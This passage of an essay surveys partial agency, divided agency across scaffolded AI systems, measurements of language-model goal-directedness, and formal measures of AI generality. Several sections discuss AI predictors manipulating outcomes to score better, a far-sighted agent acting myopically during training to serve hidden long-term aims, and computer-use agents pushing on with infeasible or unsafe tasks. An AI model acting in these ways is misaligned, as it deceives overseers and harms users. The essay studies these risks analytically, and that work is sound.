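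In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 point and the second loses 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 10. In one equilibrium, each driver goes straight one time in ten. Going straight then yields an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 points. Swerving also yields an average of −0.1, so neither driver can gain by changing only her own strategy.

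Now suppose they play many times and each learns the other's habits. A driver who always goes straight teaches her opponent to swerve, and then gains 1 point a round instead of losing 0.1. An agent with that path blocked never discovers this, because it treats the opponent's behaviour as something it can't influence. The myopic carpenter maximises a smaller goal, but this agent has the same goal as a full agent and earns fewer points.

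### Predictors that leave the world alone

A prediction can become accurate because the predictor learns about the world or because the world comes to match the prediction. We want weather forecasters to use only the first method, even if they could seed clouds to make a forecast of rain come true. Demski calls partial agency "directionality", and his main example is accurate belief, since a good predictor changes its beliefs to fit the world and never changes the world to fit its beliefs.

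Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a small test of whether a program will accept a larger penalty now to reduce its total penalty over time. The program predicts two random numbers that average zero, and its penalty is the squared error, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and can be predicted perfectly. A guess just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average penalty, but it removes the next step's penalty for the other number, which would otherwise average that number's variance. Whenever that variance is above 0.25, a program that minimised its total penalty over time would therefore guess just over 0.5 instead of zero. Programs that Krueger and colleagues trained in the ordinary way did not do so.

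Demski explains why training tends to have this result. Suppose a network can answer one question slightly wrongly in a way that makes a later question easy. Training weakens the parts of the network that produced the wrong answer. On the later question, it strengthens whichever parts answered well, but not specifically the parts that made the question easy. Other parts therefore benefit from the easier question without having been weakened, and they gradually come to dominate.

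Free riders also win in a predictor that pools many forecasting methods and weights each by its record. Suppose one method shades its forecasts to make the future more predictable, and so loses 10% of its weight each round relative to an honest method that faces the same easy questions. Even if the manipulative method starts with 100 times the honest one's weight, it falls behind after 44 rounds and soon has too little weight to influence anything.

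This argument covers manipulation that improves the score on a later question, but not a forecast that affects its own outcome. Suppose a respected forecaster publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If she says 10%, savers stay calm and the chance is 10%. If she says 95%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 95%. Both forecasts are honest. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast like this a fixed point, because it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after she has made it. But if her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, she averages −0.33 by saying 10% and −0.20 by saying 95%. So even a forecaster who cares only about this month's score does better by publishing the forecast that makes the bank likely to fail.

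*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that scoring rules designed to reward honesty can reward manipulation once forecasts influence events. Oesterheld and colleagues add that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not even a fixed point, so the forecaster gains by misreporting her beliefs. In their simulations, the error was often more than 5 to 10%. For yes-or-no questions, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as we like if the forecast has limited influence, but no rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes.

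A stop-gradient on the path from forecast to event would remove the forecaster's reason to prefer 95%, but it would not determine which of the two fixed points she chooses. So myopia and path-blocking are different conditions, and Demski accepts in the comments on his post that myopia may be the weaker one. The 2019 series that *Partial Agency* opens also includes his short story about prediction machines, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*.

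### Whether partial agents stay partial

Partial agents are everywhere, which Demski calls the partial agency paradox because he used to assume that partial agency could not last. He reasoned that an agent that uses one more path does better, so any process that selects for success should favour it, and engineers who block a path would be working against constant selection pressure. He tentatively suggests that selection produces partial agents by default. To learn, a system has to try roughly the same thing many times and compare the results. This divides its experience into episodes, and training can't easily reward an action for effects outside its episode.

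A commenter on *Partial Agency* argued that to train a full agent, we would need to stand outside the universe, run its whole history with the agent in it, score the result, adjust the agent and start again. A learner inside the world sees only fragments of one history and usually treats them as independent, so it misses how one fragment affects the next. On this view, any learner inside its environment must be partial. Demski accepted this account of ideal training but not the explanation for partial agency, because the pool of forecasting methods need not treat its data as independent, and the methods that manipulate still lose.

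The objections in the comments have force because both arguments are about what training rewards and leave open what a trained system will do. A far-sighted agent might behave myopically during training because that serves its long-term aims. Far-sighted pursuit of a goal might also be simpler to encode than pursuit with an exception, so training might find it first. Demski grants that manipulators could be common early on for this reason, but expects them to lose eventually. The reader who thought every learner must be partial was not reassured either. A system that can reason and wants something about the whole of history could work through the same arguments and drop the restriction.

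There is some experimental evidence, but it comes from toy settings. Krueger and colleagues had agents play a prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves. Defecting always gives an agent more immediate reward, but cooperating gives it more in the long run. They set the discount factor γ to 0, so that only immediate reward counted, and simple learning algorithms defected, as intended. Then they added population-based training, which runs many learners and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the agents now cooperated with their future selves, although the rewards and discount factor were unchanged. Cooperation had produced higher rewards by the time the learners were compared, so population-based training could select for it. One standard algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes cooperated even without population-based training.

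Their remedy was to move the learners between copies of the environment, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from its earlier actions. This worked in the small tests but not in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further. Whether an agent stays partial therefore seems to depend on the whole selection process, including parts that engineers may not think of as training, such as a company's practice of keeping whichever model earned the most last quarter.

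### Agency divided between systems

The agents discussed so far are single systems that ignore some of their options, but agency can also be incomplete in each of several systems that work together. An agent needs goals, awareness of its situation, an ability to plan and some means of acting. AI agents don't need to have all four in one system, though it is natural to imagine them that way because a person has all four in one body.

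A driver with a navigation device supplies the goal and the steering, while the device plans the route. An executor carries out the will of someone who has died, so one person sets the goals and another does everything else. Many AI products divide the work in a similar way. A user writes a goal, a language model proposes steps, and ordinary software sends the emails or runs the code. Engineers call the software that connects these parts scaffolding.

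A planner in such an arrangement may have no goals of its own. Someone can explain how a burglar would get into a house without wanting to burgle it. In principle, then, people could use very strong planning without building a system that has goals. But training a system to plan well might also give it goals, and these could bias its plans toward them.

We can apply Kenton and colleagues' test to the combined system by checking whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects. If the council closes a bridge, the device receives the update and the driver takes another road, so the driver and device together pass. If the map is years old, the device can't receive updates and the driver obeys it blindly, the pair fails because it keeps heading for the closed bridge, even though all four components are still present. The components form an agent only if information about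 the effects of actions reaches the component that plans. The executor and the will also pass, since the executor would adjust to a change in tax law, but their goal is fixed because the person who set it can't reconsider.

In these examples at least one component is a person, and so already an agent, but an agent can also be made entirely of components that are not agents. A text file containing a goal, a chatbot that answers when prompted, a log of recent events and a script that executes commands are not agents individually, at least by everyday standards. If the script keeps sending the goal and the latest results to the chatbot, the arrangement can detect that an approach has failed and try another, so by the test it is an agent.

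The division is rarely clean, though. What is worth noticing depends on the goal, and good plans often include gathering information, so a component built to report on one kind of situation may serve a different goal badly. Combining components also doesn't always bring a system closer to full agency. For example, two departments that each guard their own budget can waste money that either would have saved alone. Demski asks whether partial agents are really collections of full agents holding each other back, and finds this slightly true but not very useful, because it explains partial agents by assuming full ones.

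A system can also plan further ahead than some of its parts. In Farquhar and colleagues' training method, a myopic learner, which looks only one step ahead, receives part of its reward from an overseer who judges how useful each step will be later on. Together they can carry out a long plan because the overseer provides the foresight.

### How fully language models use their abilities

An agent can also use a path but not use it enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far language models apply the abilities they have to a goal in the prompt:

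$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual score}-\text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of its abilities}-\text{random score}}$$

If random stacking gives a 15 cm tower and the model's abilities would allow a 17 cm one, a model that builds a 16.5 cm tower has a goal-directedness of 0.75. A clumsy model that does its best still scores 1 on this measure, whereas MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives lower scores to unskilled agents.

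The models worked with three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height, so four readings were twice as reliable as one. In another, they knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. In a third, they also had to build the towers, while the software replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The last task combined everything.

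To estimate what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested the component skills separately, such as measuring one block or building a specified tower. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which the model performed every step as well as it had in isolation. They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks.

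Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have reached it. All eight took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a worse tower than it could have without taking them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers but no better than the others when they also had to plan them. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it", but still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

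The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about each model. The Gemini models also did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation, so length alone doesn't explain most of the shortfall. But the experiment measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. If developers had trained a model to finish quickly, taking too few measurements would serve that goal. Everitt and colleagues tested only models that are now old, and they left out models trained to reason at length because these often made up the environment's replies.

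*Just Do It!?* (2025) reports what looks like the opposite fault. It tested models that operate a computer on tasks where the right response was often to stop or ask, such as a request for a 20,000 GB swap partition, far larger than the disk. On average, the models showed "blind goal-directedness", continuing regardless of whether a task was feasible or safe, in 80.8% of cases. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 63.3%. These results are compatible with the block experiments, because a model that rushes to finish a task may both skip measurements and overlook reasons to stop.

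A wrong move can also come from a false belief, which no study of behaviour alone can rule out. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also examines the internal representations of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it navigates grids drawn in text. On average, the model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

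They also trained a small classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions got only about 70% of squares right, but on average 57.9% of the model's mistakes would have been good moves on the reconstructed grid. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good. Changing the activity the classifier read from, one layer at a time, did not alter the model's moves, so the model may not use the reconstructed map to choose them. Still, some behaviour that looks like partial pursuit of a goal is probably full pursuit based on an inaccurate map.

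### Partial agency without partial generality, and the reverse

A partial agent can be fully general. An ideal agent could be able to learn any subject and plan over any length of time, yet never do anything to influence whether people switch it off. Ordinary honest people are partial agents in the same way, though they are less than fully general. An honest person may know exactly how to commit fraud and still not do it, so her restraint doesn't show a lack of ability. Everitt and colleagues observe that many ethical principles rely on partial goal-directedness, since it is good to make money but not by fraud.

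Myopia is the hardest case to tell apart from limited generality, because an agent that doesn't care about next week may act just like one that can't plan that far ahead. One way to distinguish them is to pay the agent today for a long-term plan. If a myopic carpenter who understands her trade is offered £50 this afternoon for the best ten-day schedule, she will write "sharpen the tools on the first nine days", but a carpenter who can't plan won't.

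Conversely, a very narrow system can be a full agent. Suppose a program compares all 1,024 possible schedules for the carpenter's ten days and picks the one that earns the most. It can do nothing else, but it takes account of every effect that her choices have on her earnings. AlphaGo comes close to this on a much larger scale. It chose its moves for their effect on the final result, and Farquhar and colleagues recall that its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players until the game was over. AlphaGo could act only by choosing Go moves, which limited its generality but not how fully it pursued its goal.

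## How generality can be measured

A person is clearly more general than a mouse, and a mouse is more general than AlphaGo. It is harder to compare a mouse with a chatbot, or two chatbots when one knows more languages and the other is better at using a web browser. To settle such cases, researchers have proposed several measures of how much a system can do or learn. The measures differ mainly in which tasks they include and how much weight they give each task.

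### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and summarized them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this precise, they treated every environment as a game. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one game, the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if she is right. With fair coins she should always guess one, but if they turn out to be biased she should change her guess.

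An agent's universal intelligence is its reward in every such game, added up with weights:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V is the agent's average total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count far more than complicated ones.

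There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the right answer to "What follows 2, 4, 6, 8?" is 10, even though the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the next one. Under this weighting, agents that expect simple patterns will do well on average.

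Deep Blue scores very badly on this measure because it can only play chess. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, playing perfectly would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, to its score. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that records how much reward each action has brought after each observation, and repeats the best action nine times in ten. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it would find something to exploit in almost any simple environment. A version that remembers two steps can also win games in which it has to alternate its actions. A version that looks two steps ahead will climb a playground slide to get the reward for sliding down, while versions that look only one step ahead stay at the bottom and collect a small reward for resting. The score generally rises with each improvement. It reaches its maximum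 with AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which considers every computable environment that fits its experience and which no computer could run.

The formula therefore ranks some simple agents sensibly, but it mixes generality with capability. Suppose there are only four environments, weighted as shown for machine A.

| Environment | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing coins | 1/2 | 1/8 |
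| Climbing a slide | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Running a maze | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Playing chess | 1/8 | 1/2 |

On machine A, a specialist program that guesses coins perfectly and fails at everything else scores 0.5. A mediocre generalist that earns half the available reward in each of the four environments also scores 0.5. If either score later rose, we couldn't tell from the score alone whether the agent had learned something new or got better at what it could already do.

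The weights also depend on the "reference machine", the computer or programming language in which we write the shortest programs. A language with the rules of chess built in, such as machine B's, can describe chess in a single command. A program that plays perfect chess but fails at everything else scores 0.125 on machine A, a quarter of the all-rounder's score, but ties with the all-rounder on machine B.

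Legg and Hutter knew about this problem, but they expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice can make a large difference in principle. For any rule that a computer can follow, such as "always press the left button", they construct weights that strongly favour an environment which behaves normally while the agent follows the rule and gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. Under these weights, an agent that always presses left can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it is scored with weights other than its own. Leike and Hutter call the score "entirely subjective". Nobody would choose such weights for a real test, and their proof doesn't show that sensible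 reference machines disagree much. But the formula doesn't determine which machines are sensible, and Leike and Hutter saw no prospect of an answer.

The score also depends on a narrower range of environments than it appears to. Almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that those that take 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine the score. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, too few to describe an environment that tests bridge design, so being able to design a bridge would directly add almost nothing to the score.

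No program can calculate K in general, so universal intelligence is a definition and not a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for a practical version. Another approach is to replace K with a measure that also counts how long the program takes to run, which a computer can calculate. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test did this for puzzles in which people continue a series of letters. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14. (The answers are m and d.)

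### Success at each level of difficulty

If every task has a difficulty rating, generality can be separated from capability. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) call an agent fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low. On this view, a child who can solve all the easy puzzles in a book and none of the others is fully general but not very capable.

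Let ψ(h) be the fraction of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. Its capability Ψ is the area under this curve, and its generality Γ is the inverse of the curve's spread S:

$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh\qquad S=\sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh-\Psi^2}\qquad \Gamma=\frac{1}{S}$$

The integral inside the square root gives extra weight to success on hard tasks. If an agent solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, the two terms cancel and the spread is zero. If we swap some of its successes on easy tasks for successes on hard ones, its capability stays the same but its spread grows.

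For example, suppose that difficulties run from 0 to 10 and that one pupil solves all the tasks up to 4, half of those from 4 to 6, and none above 6. Her capability is 4 + 1 = 5. The integral is 8 + 5 = 13, so her spread is √(26 − 25) = 1 and her generality is 1. A classmate who solves half of the tasks at every level also has a capability of 5, but his integral is 25, so his spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and his generality is 0.2. The table also shows the two extreme cases.

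| What the pupil solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Everything up to 4, half from 4 to 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

These numbers depend on the units. If the same difficulties ran from 0 to 100, every generality would be ten times smaller. Under this formula, even a pupil who can't solve anything counts as perfectly general, because his spread is zero. To compare different tests, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 for an agent that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, 0 for one whose success doesn't depend on difficulty, and negative for one that does worse on easy tasks than on hard ones.

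One advantage of this measure is that the examiner doesn't have to divide the tasks into domains beforehand. In one of their examples, two agents each get 15 out of 24 questions right. One gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. The other misses some questions at every level of difficulty because it knows nothing about one of four subjects. Its mistakes on easy questions reveal this gap even if the examiner hasn't noticed that there are four subjects.

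But the curve records only how many tasks an agent solves at each level. Of two pupils who each solve half the tasks at every level, one may know all the arithmetic and no geometry, while the other may get a random half of both right. Both score 0.2 on the measure, although only the first has mastered any part of the field.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measure to results from people, animals and computer programs, including these:

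| Test | Subjects | Basis for difficulty | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting dots in a maze | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Complexity of the pattern | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted pictures | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | Degree of distortion | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | Number of smells | 0.28 | 0.16 |
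| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | Ranking of the results | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | Results of a reference group | 0.91 | 0.14 |

On the letter series, people were usually more general than the programs. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet scored very well and solved some difficult series, but they missed simple ones with other kinds of pattern, so their generality was lower than most people's. People also had the highest generality and capability on the picture test. When the pictures were only slightly distorted, people and macaques always scored above 0.6, and none of the neural networks did. On another benchmark, though, simple learning programs had about the same capability as people and were more general. All of these systems date from 2021 or earlier.

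The rats' results are the most surprising, because their success fell only slightly as the number of smells grew, with no clear limit. Tests of animal memory often assume that a rat can remember a certain number of smells perfectly and fails beyond that. The results might mean that the rats' memory is patchy or that the number of smells is not what makes the task hard for them, and we can't tell which from a low generality score.

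Some psychologists have suspected that people's abilities become more specialised as they become more capable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found little sign of this. In most of their tests, the more capable subjects were at least about as general as the others. The correlation of 0.92 between capability and generality on the picture test is probably too high, because the range of difficulty was small and anyone who got nearly everything right was bound to score high on generality.

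Comparing scores between tests is also risky. The table does not show that orangutans are more general than people. An orangutan task counted as hard if most of the orangutans did badly on it, so their success falls with difficulty partly because of how difficulty was defined. This raises their generality score.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

A system could get a perfect score on all these tests by looking up the answers in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter say that a table that worked in a huge range of environments would be just as intelligent as a learner that did equally well. Chollet disagrees because he thinks skill is only the output of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what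 the system knows at the start, and experience is what it practises on. Generalisation is difficult when the new tasks are very unlike the ones it has practised.

For example, suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game until each wins 80% of the time, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000. A test of skill would score them equally, but Chollet's measure puts the quick learner far ahead. If the quick learner started with a strategy guide for a nearly identical game, most of its lead disappears, because it already knew much of what it seemed to learn. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* expresses the idea as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required. Chollet's own formula measures these quantities with algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of shortest programs, so it also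 depends on the choice of reference machine.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* concludes that a more intelligent system in this sense is also more general, since a better learner can apply its intelligence to more skills. This doesn't follow if the learner is good at only one kind of learning. Clark's nutcracker, a bird, memorises where it has hidden thousands of seeds. Few animals could learn so many locations, but this gives us no reason to think that it could learn a card game. In Chollet's definition, the breadth comes from the phrase "over a scope of tasks", and someone has to choose the scope. He recommends testing general AI against human intelligence, with roughly the knowledge that humans start with. This makes the measure usable, but it may not give full credit to a system with broad, very inhuman abilities.

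Others doubt that efficient learning is the right thing to measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object that scores on abstract puzzles, including the ARC puzzles Chollet designed, do not predict how well language models answer questions, summarise or write code. They prefer to measure generality directly, by checking how many tasks a model can do and how reliably it does them. This is easier, but it brings back the problem Chollet was trying to avoid, since a developer can make a model score as general by training it on every task in the test.

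### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Its columns separate narrow systems from general ones, and its six rows grade performance against people. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe them, the rows rise from no AI through "Emerging" to "Competent" (matching the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (the 90th), "Virtuoso" (the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", and the broad systems of around 2024 count as "Emerging AGI".

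The grid measures capability and generality separately, but it has only two columns, neither of which fits partially general agents. Lassiter and Bent note that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel created their own scale of generality partly for this reason. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) instead adds a middle column, "broad", for systems that handle complex tasks in several domains.

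More columns would not fully separate the two dimensions, because Morris and colleagues define generality in terms of performance. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definition as the range of tasks for which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". Suppose that out of 100 tasks, a system is at the 95th percentile on 40, at the 60th on another 50 and at the 10th on the rest. It reaches the "Competent" threshold on 90 tasks but the "Expert" threshold on only 40. It is therefore general at the Competent level but fairly narrow at the Expert level, and we can't say how general it is without choosing a level.

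Some of the same researchers have since proposed replacing the columns with a profile of scores on separate mental faculties. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They would give an AI system and a representative sample of adults with a secondary education the same tasks, then record the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. Strength in one faculty can't make up for weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues suspect that a system that beats 99% of people on nine faculties but only 20% on memory will fail at some tasks that most people can do.

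So far they have drawn profiles only for imaginary systems. They say good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The gap for learning is serious because Chollet thinks learning is exactly what we should measure. They also want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, and admit that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when someone hands her a calculator.

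### Choosing, weighting and ranking tasks

These measures all require someone to decide which tasks to include, and most also require weighting the tasks or ranking them by difficulty. Each of these decisions can change the result.

A generality score depends on how the list of domains is divided. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* picks five domains from a psychological theory of human abilities and gives a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each. If we average marks like these, a system with full marks in three domains and nothing in two has a generality of 0.6. If we split one of its good domains into two, such as reading and writing, its score rises to 0.67 even though the system hasn't changed. Splitting one of its bad domains instead, such as seeing and hearing, lowers the score to 0.5. A longer list doesn't solve the problem, because we can always divide some parts of it more finely than others.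 Legg and Hutter's solution is to include every computable environment, but then how much each one counts depends on the choice of reference machine.

Some philosophers think that no way of weighting environments could be right. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, contrast "realists", who believe intelligence is a single universal capacity, with "pluralists", who believe in many capacities that have no common scale. They point out that Legg and Hutter's sum makes sense only if environments are comparable. Desert ants, for instance, find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This works well on featureless ground but would be disastrous in a forest, where animals do better with landmarks. Realists reply that both methods solve the same problem of finding a good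 path. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a human description, and that an ant in a desert and a bird in a forest have different problems.

This disagreement matters less for generality than it seems to. Even if crossing a desert and crossing a forest have nothing in common, an animal that can do both has a wider range than one that can cross only the desert. No positive weights will reverse that ranking if the animal that can do both is also at least as good at everything else. We need weights only when each animal can do something the other can't. This is Dung's rule for comparing agents, with tasks in place of dimensions, and it leaves many pairs unranked for the same reason. It may also explain why Legg and Hutter found that the order of their simple learners didn't depend much on the reference machine, since each new version could do roughly everything the previous one could and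 a little more.

Ranking tasks by difficulty is the hardest of the three, because tasks that are easy for people may be hard for machines and vice versa. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers, for example, is very hard for most people but trivial for a calculator. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems match or beat experts on many benchmarks, but simple errors can still derail them in long projects. It calls their abilities "jagged". On Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure, a jagged system's generality depends heavily on whose sense of difficulty we use. Suppose a machine solves exactly half of a set of tasks whose difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Its generality is infinite if we rank the tasks it solves as the easiest, and 0.14 if we rank them as the hardest.

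We can make any set of results look perfectly general if we rank the tasks by difficulty after seeing those results. A meaningful ranking therefore has to come from something else, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest using properties of the tasks themselves. But more than one property may be suitable. In another of their tests, 419 programs sorted iris flowers into three species. They first rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten flowers most like it belonged to other species. By that standard, the most capable program was a neural network and the most general was a kind of decision tree, which classifies flowers through a series of questions. They then rated difficulty by how many questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. The most capable program was now a linear discriminant, a simple statistical method, and the most general was a support vector machine. Both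 standards are reasonable, so which program is most general depends on the standard we choose.

The letter series are more encouraging. Their difficulty was calculated from the complexity of the pattern, without any data about people, but it still predicted fairly well which series people would get wrong. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think that a universal measure of difficulty may be possible, perhaps based on the resources that a task requires. One kind of puzzle isn't much evidence for that, and difficulty can't depend on complexity alone. Legg and Hutter themselves describe an environment with a very complicated structure that gives the full reward whatever the agent does, which makes it as easy as a task can be, however complex it is.

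### The no-free-lunch objection

A more radical objection is that no agent can be more general than any other. Roughly stated, David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem is that all methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter cite Edmonds among those who have concluded that universal intelligence is impossible.

A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a program is shown three digits, one at a time, each 0 or 1, and has to guess the second and third before they appear. One program always guesses that the last digit will repeat, and another always guesses that it will change. There are eight possible sequences. The first program gets both guesses right for 000 and 111, one right for 001, 011, 100 and 110, and none right for 010 and 101, so it averages one correct guess out of two. The second program also averages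 one, because it is right whenever the first is wrong. A cleverer program wouldn't do better, because whatever digits it has seen, half of the sequences that begin with those digits continue with 0 and half with 1.

Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they do not weight all environments equally. With unequal weights, one method can be better than another overall. In the example, suppose that 000 and 111 each have a weight of 1/4 and the other six sequences each have a weight of 1/12. The repeater then averages 1.33 correct guesses, and the other method averages 0.67.

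This answers the mathematical objection, but it leaves open whether the real world favours simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these particular weights. An agent that expects simple patterns can go wrong. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who points to twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and hands each one over if you say "yes". He has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth, by which point any sensible person is saying it every time. For any habit of reasoning, someone can invent an environment where it does badly. Leike and Hutter cite a result by Laurent Orseau that even AIXI doesn't eventually learn to act optimally in every computable environment.

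The best evidence that the real world is structured enough is what people have done in it. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out on their If Anyone Builds It page, humans have flown faster than a peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles an hour, and gone deeper than a sperm whale. If aircraft and submarines had nothing in common with what our ancestors dealt with, brains that evolved to make spears would have been no help in designing them. These domains must therefore share some regularities, though not necessarily the ones with the shortest programs. A mind that expected solid objects to stay solid and causes to act nearby might do better on Earth than one that favoured short descriptions, but worse in most of the environments in Legg and Hutter's sum. So the no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out general agents, but any agent's generality is relative to a set of environments with something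 in common.

Yudkowsky and Soares call an intelligence more general if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, through a wider range of complicated challenges. They concede that no mature formal theory of generality exists, and they have no way to quantify environments and challenges that would turn this into a formal definition. They mention Legg and Hutter's formula only in a note. That formula and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' curves are both precise, but we lack a good reason to prefer one reference machine, ranking or scope to another. We can still say that humans are more general than fruit flies, because humans come out ahead on almost any reasonable choice. A claim that one chatbot is 20% more general than another may depend more on the test writer's choices than on the chatbots. We can avoid some of these choices by staying within a single environment and measuring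 how many sub-goals, n, an agent can string together and by what fraction, δ, its chance of success falls short of the best possible.

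## What an agent must contain as it becomes more general

Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It page describes two newcomers to a town, Alice, who has memorised routes, and Beth, who has a map. Both can drive to the hardware store. Alice may well be faster on the routes she knows, because Beth has to plan hers. But Beth can find a way around rush-hour traffic, and what she has learned would help her design the streets of another town. A driver who can get anywhere would seem to need something like Beth's map. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed, at least about machines, proposing in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that the world is its own best model and that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses.

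Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is general enough, an observer can work out from its choices alone how its environment behaves. They use "world model" to mean estimates of the probability that each action in each state will lead to any given next state. Other researchers use the term more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists video generators and learned simulators among the things people call world models.

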